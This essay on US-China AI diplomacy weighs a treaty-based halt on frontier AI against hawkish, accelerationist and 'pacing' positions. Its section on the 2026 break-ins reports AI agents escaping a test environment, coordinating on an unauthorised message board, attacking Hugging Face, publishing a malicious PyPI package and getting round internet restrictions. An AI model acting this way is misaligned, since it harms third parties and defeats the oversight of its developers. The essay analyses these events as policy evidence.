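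Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the same day that the two presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

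Only the American side has described this understanding. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it was not in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* said that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military AI. It isn't clear whether an officer could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

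Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more kinds of operation. But both governments are building up their military AI. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for AI and drones. Two Senate bills that would protect human judgement in American military decisions had not passed by November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026).

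### How far short of a halt do these agreements fall?

None of the agreements limits the training of more capable AI in either country. The table compares what the governments have made public with what they have not decided or explained.

| Agreement | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue, September | Talks about risks and benefits, due to meet by November | Any commitment to restrict AI |
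| Incident channel, September | Agreement in principle to share information about serious incidents | Which incidents count, and how the channel would work |
| Military understanding, November | Bessent's account of it on television | A text, a definition of human involvement, and any monitoring |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump's announcement | What they are and when they would apply |

The summits have not completed the first step of MIRI's suggested route to a treaty, because they produced neither chip tracking nor a joint promise not to start AI cyberattacks. The incident channel would provide part of the second step, which includes secure communications between the two governments.

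Progress on the channel has been slow. In September the White House said the two countries would set it up, but two months later The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to explore it. Even on trade, a much older subject for diplomats, the Board of Trade that followed the May summit did not meet until 13 November. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that a key test of the summits was whether the two governments could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

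Trump also objects to international rules more strongly than he supports guardrails. In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". At the same meeting, Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had already rejected global standards at the United Nations in September.

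Despite these objections, Trump could still negotiate a deal with Xi without accepting rules from a global body. He has said of the danger from AI that "it's all between us and China", and after Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he added that he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets, so Trump would probably reject it even if China signed.

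Trump's policy on data centres also conflicts with Plan A, which would move nearly all American data centres to Mongolia. On 20 November he said "we're not going to allow" American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried.

Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. However, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty. Trump could make a less formal agreement by himself, but a later president could abandon it just as easily.

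### Could pressure over chips change Beijing's mind?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein don't expect goodwill to produce an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, October 2026), they argue that China will reject any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Pacing means slowing AI development without prohibiting it. They think Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a deal that binds both countries.

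If both countries slow down equally, the one that is ahead stays ahead. China would give up its chance of overtaking America in return for a lower risk of disaster, and might well think this a bad deal. In the low-risk version of the earlier two-country example, which uses invented numbers, a race has a 10% chance of disaster. China values an American victory at 0.5 and wins 20% of the races that avoid disaster, so racing is worth 0.54 to it. It would think a slowdown a bad deal if the slowdown were worth less than that.

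If a pacing deal cut the chance of disaster to 2% but guaranteed that America wins, it would be worth 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 to China, so China would refuse. The second row of the table shows what happens if trade restrictions cut China's chance of winning, and the third if Beijing becomes more worried about the risk. The last column gives the value of a halt by both countries, which the earlier example set at 0.80.

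| What changes | Racing | Pacing, with China always second | Mutual halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| China's chance of winning the race falls to 5% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Beijing thinks a race has a 25% chance of disaster | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

In this example, Beijing would accept second place if pressure cut its chance of winning below about 9%. It would also accept second place without any pressure if it thought a race had more than about an 18% chance of ending in disaster. The warnings in Qiushi would therefore matter a great deal if China's leaders believed them, and persuading those leaders might be as effective as threatening them.

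A mutual halt is worth more to China than either alternative in every row. MIRI's draft would put both countries under the same limit on training, so China would not be locked into second place. Salib and Goldstein's objection therefore applies much more to pacing than to a halt. A halt would require America to give up its lead, so America is the country that would need persuading, as in the earlier example.

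Chips are the obvious trade to restrict, because Chinese AI depends heavily on American chips. But Washington has already used much of this leverage. The restrictions of 16 November aim to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. Threatening to end the remaining sales would therefore put less pressure on China than before, so Washington might get further by offering to relax the controls if China agreed to slow down. That would be awkward, because Washington justifies the controls on the grounds that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces.

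The leverage may also shrink over time. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Trump, by contrast, said of the same policy that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

Jeremie Harris, a physicist and China hawk who fears that superintelligence will soon compete with humans for control of the planet, has described a harsher form of pressure. According to the Hindustan Times column, he imagines a disaster like Chernobyl that convinces Trump of the danger. Trump calls Xi, who either doesn't believe him or thinks China is winning. America then has to find a way to monitor Chinese training from outside and threaten severe reprisals if China crosses American red lines. Unlike a trade deal, this would need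 little cooperation from Beijing, but it would bring back the danger of threatening a nuclear power.

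## How have hawks and accelerationists answered?

People who reject a halt agree more about policy than about AI. Hawks accept that AI could decide which country dominates the others, so they think stopping is too dangerous. Accelerationists doubt that superintelligence is near and worry that fear of it will hold back a useful technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the hawks' argument. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, is the best-known accelerationist in Washington.

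Trump uses both arguments. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026).

### Losing to China would be worse

In May 2025 Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, people might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". People who worry about AI disagreed online about his answer. One critic blamed *AI 2027*, because most of its story is about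 an arms race with a Chinese company. Another thought it an achievement that a vice president had not dismissed a pause outright.

Bessent was blunter on 8 September 2026, when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, a much larger group than those who want a halt. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

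A hawk can argue this way without denying that AI might escape control. Extinction is only a possibility, whereas a Chinese government that alone had superintelligence might rule everyone else for good. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, if a Chinese dictatorship is worth 20 points out of 100, racing beats seeking a halt only when the winner has at least a 54% chance of controlling its AI. If the dictatorship is worth −50 points, which is worse than extinction, the threshold falls to 42%. Fear of Beijing therefore makes racing more attractive, but seeking a halt is still better for someone who thinks control is unlikely.

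Halt advocates reply that Vance was asked about America pausing alone, which few of them want. Nate Soares of MIRI argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the United States, China and other countries should stop together. Vance doubted whether China would pause too, and verification is meant to settle that. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is harder to assess, because Washington has not publicly proposed a halt to Beijing.

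Some Chinese commentators talk as Bessent expects. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Bessent could cite this as proof that China will race, while halt advocates could say it proves that American talk of winning gives China a reason to race. Gao spoke for a think tank, so his remark is weak evidence for either claim.

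Vance has also described a more ordinary military danger. In Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he told the radio host Glenn Beck that he didn't want American soldiers to have muskets while the Chinese had M-16 rifles. He meant AI that helps to design weapons and makes missiles more accurate. Competition over this kind of AI is the first of Mark Beall's two races, and a prohibition on superintelligence need not end it. But a strict limit on training general models, such as MIRI's, would also restrict some military systems, and Vance could fairly object to that.

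Of those who make this argument, Trump is the least alarmed about China. On the day he said that whoever wins AI wins, he also said that Beijing had been "very fair with us over the last number of years" and that Xi wanted to get along. Someone who believes this has little reason to think a Chinese lead would be worse than extinction. Trump seems to want America to stay first mainly because it benefits America.

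### A lead is the best defence

On 20 November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, The Straits Times reported. Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos* reports that he also said every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems four months earlier. Trump has applied the same reasoning to AI risk in general, saying in September that winning would help to address the dangers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

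The argument makes good sense for cyberattacks. The country with the best model can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers with weaker models discover them. A lead of a few months may be enough if companies install the repairs quickly. Under a halt, anyone could still download the Chinese models already released, and defenders couldn't train better ones. But the same limit on training would apply to attackers, and America could use its larger stock of chips to run more copies of the models it has.

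Halt advocates mainly object that a lead over China protects America from people with weaker AI but not from an American system that escapes its makers. Bessent treats the danger as foreign, so his argument doesn't address loss of control.

An American lead also helps to produce the models Bessent fears. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text and other data that models process) from Claude, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government might have known. Bessent wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, since a ban on buying chips makes little sense if companies can rent them. That would slow China, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from learning from American models.

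Bessent is open to talks with China. On 10 November he said the two countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the talks as a way to reconcile competition with responsibility, and rejected the labels "hawk" and "dove" for himself. His position could include shared safety tests, but not a limit that would end the competition.

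### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the hawkish answer closest to the halt advocates' own thinking. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could give one country control of the others and that its makers could lose control of it. They also oppose a secret American crash programme to build it first, because China would respond.

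They propose that governments rely on sabotage. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. If one country seems close to superintelligence, its rivals face either domination or a disaster that could reach them too.
2. They therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can escalate gradually, from spying to secretly spoiling training runs, then to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally to bombing data centres.
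4. Data centres are large and fragile, so such attacks would probably work.
5. Every government knows this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that countries would break a treaty unless it was backed by a threat of force. They want governments to make their threats clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection, so that a crisis is less likely to turn into a war.

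MIRI took the proposal seriously, and in April 2025 David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, published *Refining MAIM*, which describes the changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone. A threat deters only if the other side knows which act will trigger it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but recursive self-improvement can begin gradually in ordinary data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI have already started using their best models to train the next ones, and no rival has bombed their data centres, so either they have not crossed the line or nobody intends to enforce it.

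Spies would also have to discover a dangerous project and convince their leaders in time for sabotage to stop it, and they may not have enough time if AI improves suddenly. If governments strike early to be safe, they may attack a project that posed no danger, and the country they attack may retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only delay a project, since a government can copy a model's weights to another site.

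Deterrence and a treaty are less opposed than *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. MIRI's draft treaty also allows countries to sabotage or bomb a forbidden project as a last resort. It adds a written limit, tracked chips and inspectors, which would make violations much clearer. The threat of force could also help the treaty. In Gan's model, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. If sabotage cut a caught cheat's score from 1.0 to 0, a 22% chance would be enough, or 26% if the cheat saw only a 50% chance of the threat being carried out.

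### The warnings were wrong

Accelerationists start from a different picture of AI. In August 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes at length. He pointed out that five large American companies were competing closely, so none controlled the technology. He expected many specialised products instead of "a single superintelligence capturing all the value", with open models doing most of the work at a fraction of the cost. He also claimed that AI models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to give them goals, prompt them and check their work.

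Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. Developers have also gone beyond GPT-4 dozens of times since the 2023 letter, and millions of people have used the resulting models without a catastrophe. PauseAI still uses GPT-4 as its limit, so it should explain why that limit is still right.

But halt advocates' central prediction is about superintelligence, which nobody has built, so the absence of disaster in 2025 could not refute it. Sceptics have some reason to complain that the prediction is hard to test, because only building superintelligence would settle it, and if the prediction is right, that would kill everyone. Halt advocates therefore need evidence from weaker systems, and they got some in the summer of 2026.

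Sacks also saw competition as a protection, whereas halt advocates see it as a cause of the danger. Having five rivals has the benefit of making it harder for one company to seize power, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more teams usually mean less caution. Both can be true, because Sacks was worried about who would control AI, while the model is about whether AI would be controlled at all.

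### The break-ins of 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* opens with OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. Many agents can run on the same model at once. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents from the test probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

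The testing nonprofit METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during security tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Mythos 5 had created a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 systems.

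These incidents count against Sacks's claim that models need people to direct and check every step. He was still partly right, because people had given the agents their task and the agents were trying to do well in a test. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A system can be dangerous even when people choose its final goal, because it can choose harmful steps towards that goal. Halt advocates fear that more capable systems will do the same.

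Loss of control, as halt advocates use the term, also means that nobody can stop the system, which did not happen in these incidents. OpenAI contained its agents once it understood what they had done, and the available accounts don't describe an agent that made itself impossible to shut down. The agents were also taking tests of hacking ability, so breaking into a computer was close to what they were supposed to do. Anthropic's tests were badly configured, so human carelessness is part of the explanation. A laboratory that sets up its tests properly might avoid some of these failures.

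The delay before OpenAI recognised its own agents is more worrying. A week's delay was tolerable with these agents, but it might not be with a system that could copy itself and hide. The incidents are good evidence that laboratories can fail to contain their agents and be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a far more capable AI would be to seek power, because the agents seem to have been trying to understand their test better.

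### Rules help Chinese developers

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and cost about 40% less. Sacks, who by then had given up his title but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, called this "concerning". He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

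Sacks wants targeted measures against particular risks and otherwise "permissionless innovation", which he credits for America's success with the internet. In January, he had warned in Davos that "1,200 different AI laws in the states" could make America lose the AI race. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, notes that Trump had signed an order weakening state rules a month earlier.

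His best point is that American rules don't bind a Chinese company. Five weeks before Kimi K3's release, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Under such a law, an American company might have to withhold a dangerous model while Moonshot published a similar one for anyone to download. Axios notes that American regulators could do nothing directly about the Chinese release.

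However, Kimi K3 is weak evidence that rules had already caused America to lose its lead. Anthropic's proposal was not law, and federal agencies were not yet approving models, so neither could have slowed the development of the American models that Kimi K3 beat. Bans on new data centres mostly affect models that companies will train later. In September, American agencies also accused Moonshot and other companies of extracting data from American models. If Kimi K3 benefited from this, faster American progress might have helped Moonshot too.

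In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered a similar post in which Sacks drew the same lesson from a report by the government's testing centre, CAISI. Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that too much regulation is the reason. He thinks America should at least consider working with China on AI for the global good, because a new cold war would probably end badly for everyone. His short letter offers little evidence about why the gap is closing. He also disagrees with the halt advocates on timelines, since he has long doubted that present methods will soon produce AGI.

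The objection applies to ControlAI's proposed American law and to PauseAI's call for single countries to start now. Sacks could fairly ask what either group would do if Moonshot carried on. A treaty would address this by putting Moonshot under the same rules as OpenAI. He writes that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", which is a good reason to negotiate rules that other countries accept.

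Accelerationists and hawks disagree about chip exports. Sacks describes his programme as "pro-export", while Bessent wants tighter limits on what Chinese companies can buy or rent. The administration has done some of both. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank. Halt advocates who support chip controls are therefore closer to the hawks on this question than accelerationists are.

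### A world body would be a tyranny

The investor Peter Thiel objects more to the proposed remedy for AI's dangers than to the warnings about them. In June 2025 he told Douthat that people's usual answer to such dangers is a world government. He imagined one that logged every keystroke on every computer to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, and he suspected that it would be worse than the danger itself. Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, reports that Thiel calls the people and forces that oppose technological progress "the Antichrist". Thiel thinks technology outside AI has stagnated because doomsayers have frightened people. He compares AI to the internet of the late 1990s, as something important but far short of superintelligence.

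MIRI's draft is very different from the government that Thiel describes. Inspectors would ignore personal laptops, and the American and Chinese vetoes would stop either country from using the council to rule the other. If MIRI is right that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector, Thiel's fear of an inescapable tyranny is also a reason to worry about the winner of a race.

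His objection is stronger over the long term. If researchers kept cutting the computing power that training needs, governments would have to track individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. By MIRI's figures, a single H100 chip would need 32 years to complete a banned training run. If the necessary computing power fell threefold every year, after four years the same chip could train an equally capable model in about five months.

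Scher roughly estimates that MIRI's limits on research could stretch those four years to 40 or more. But the limits would replace surveillance of chips with surveillance of scientists, which Scher admits governments could abuse. Advocates can only answer Thiel on this point by arguing that these powers are less dangerous than superintelligence, and someone who expects AI to be about as important as the internet will not accept that.

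### The pessimism is paid for

In November 2025 Sacks wrote that Americans distrust AI because rich donors have paid to frighten them. He called the donors' network a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her count, they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

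Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, as by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but also brings "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. Open Philanthropy has also funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that PauseAI wants to stop. The $1 billion therefore includes a lot of technical work and is not simply a budget for campaigning against AI.

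Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI more beneficial than harmful. The survey can't establish the cause of that gap. Two months later, Sacks told an audience in Davos that optimism is lower in Western countries in general, which makes a small group of American donors a less likely explanation. Some Republicans are worried too, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who has asked for limits on data centres.

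Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. This is a good reply to Sacks, but it is awkward for halt advocates who cite public opinion. If Adelstein is right, a halt may be less popular than general distrust of AI suggests. He adds that a risk is no less serious because rich people agree that it is serious. Sacks's interests as a venture capitalist with close ties to Silicon Valley don't make him wrong either.

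By September 2026 Sacks was questioning the companies' motives too. When Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slowdown, he told them to go ahead but to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their interest was entirely selfless, according to reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. He had earlier accused companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies widely dismiss such calls as overblown or self-serving. The charge may fit a large company that can afford to follow rules its rivals can't. It makes little sense against MIRI or PauseAI, since a halt would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training the models they hope to sell next.

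### Which answers apply to a joint halt?

Most of these answers argue against a policy that would leave China free to continue. The table sorts them by whether they would still matter if both countries stopped under inspection.

| Answer | Who relies on it | Force against a joint halt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing to China would be worse | Vance, Bessent, Trump | Only if China could cheat without anyone noticing in time |
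| A lead is the best defence | Bessent, Trump | Some, because defenders could not train better models against attackers |
| Deterrence instead of a treaty | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Considerable, as another way to enforce a stop |
| The warnings were wrong | Sacks, Trump | Considerable, if superintelligence really is far away |
| Rules help Chinese developers | Sacks | Little, because the same rules would bind them |
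| A world body would be a tyranny | Thiel | Considerable, and it grows if the halt lasts for decades |
| The pessimism is paid for | Sacks | None, because it concerns motives |

The hawks' and accelerationists' best answers are hard to combine. If AI is a set of competing tools that need constant supervision, as Sacks described it in 2025, losing a race to China would be a serious commercial and military setback, but the world would have time to recover. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, AI must be powerful enough that losing control of it would also be a disaster. Anyone who holds both views has to believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide the fate of nations and will still do what its owners want. *Superintelligence Strategy* avoids this difficulty by accepting that a country could lose control of its own AI.

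## How does a halt differ from the slowdown that AI companies now propose?

Some people who build AI now share the halt advocates' fear that it is developing too fast. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about this, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed a slowdown, which they call pacing. But they intend to keep building more capable systems.

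### What the employees asked for

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, the week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

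Many of the signers are senior figures, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. He said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down, but in a way that would not look like "collusion among the frontier labs", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

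None of this committed anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for a way to coordinate later, not for a slower pace now. People who did not yet see a need for a slowdown could therefore sign. Some signers would go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI described in a comment "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which nobody will stop alone, so everyone must agree to slow down. His argument is close to that of the halt advocates.

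### Amodei's three steps

Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

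His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government help, because it could be legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
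3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei dismisses the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. He thinks the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI wants countries to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, so Amodei's preferred time to slow down is close to when MIRI thinks it may be too late.

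### What pacing means for China

Amodei does not want the slowdown to let China overtake America and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. The Chinese government reacted with hostility two days later, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

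An example shows why he wants chip controls as well as a slowdown. Suppose American companies are 12 months (an invented figure) from a dangerous level of capability and halve their speed. They would reach that level after 24 months, giving researchers an extra year. Chinese companies are about six and a half months behind, so at their present speed they would get there after 18.5 months, before the American ones. If they could learn nothing more from American models, they would be about 13 months behind and would need 25 months.

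In this example, America keeps its lead only if copying stops helping China or China slows down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes, however, that America could probably impose milder restrictions on its companies without an agreement with Beijing. But measures that keep China behind also make the third step harder. Salib has argued that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and Amodei's plan would require China to accept something close to that.

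In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. He also proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the development of the most advanced models.

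### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work that year, mostly after their own models broke out of tests. In July OpenAI paused some testing while it improved the barriers around its models. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

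OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, described this as a pause in training, though "with tool-use" may limit it to systems that can operate other software. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October.

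These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work when something goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence that companies can stop together, because each company acted alone and decided for itself when to continue.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor could reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but none of the three measures limits how powerful a company's next model may be.

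### Pacing and a halt compared

The table compares Amodei's proposals with MIRI's draft treaty, which is the most detailed plan for a halt.

| | Pacing, as Amodei proposes it | Halt, as MIRI proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| What stops? | No training stops outright. Companies slow down and stay short of full recursive self-improvement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that makes AI more capable in general |
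| For how long? | Long enough to gain perhaps a year or two | Until superintelligence would be safe, possibly decades |
| Who decides when to resume or speed up? | Companies, with outside evaluators checking them, and governments if they pass a law | A council led by the United States and China, acting by consensus |
| Must China join? | No. Democracies can start while chip controls hold China back | Yes |
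| Is superintelligence still the goal? | Companies keep building towards ever more powerful AI | Nobody may build it during the halt, though people might do so later |

The difference in duration comes from a disagreement about alignment. Amodei thinks careful engineering can make the risks very small, so an extra year or two would help a great deal. If MIRI is right that present methods would probably fail, researchers would need new methods and would be unlikely to find them that quickly. Plan A falls between the two because it lets training continue for years under joint limits before a long stop.

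Neither MIRI nor the companies rule out building superintelligence one day. But under a halt, companies would have to prove safety before continuing, while pacing lets them continue unless someone finds a reason to stop them. If evaluators couldn't tell whether a model was deceiving them, for example, a halt would prevent companies from building a more powerful one. Under pacing, companies might spend longer on tests, but Amodei doesn't say they would have to stop.

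A halt is also easier to measure than a slowdown. Inspectors can work out whether a training run passed 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made this objection to pacing on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

### Progress, or cover for building on?

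People who want stronger restrictions have welcomed the employees' letter much more than the companies' plans. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and said it raised his hopes of human survival. He thought its cautious wording was a strength because people could sign without agreeing about how large the danger was.

Mowshowitz was more critical of Amodei's second essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI can be safe if companies build it carefully enough. Amodei also doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong in time to stop. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and most halt advocates disagree mainly about whether China would agree to one. Otherwise, fear of China is not his decisive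 reason for refusing to stop. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, suggest that he wouldn't support such a pause.

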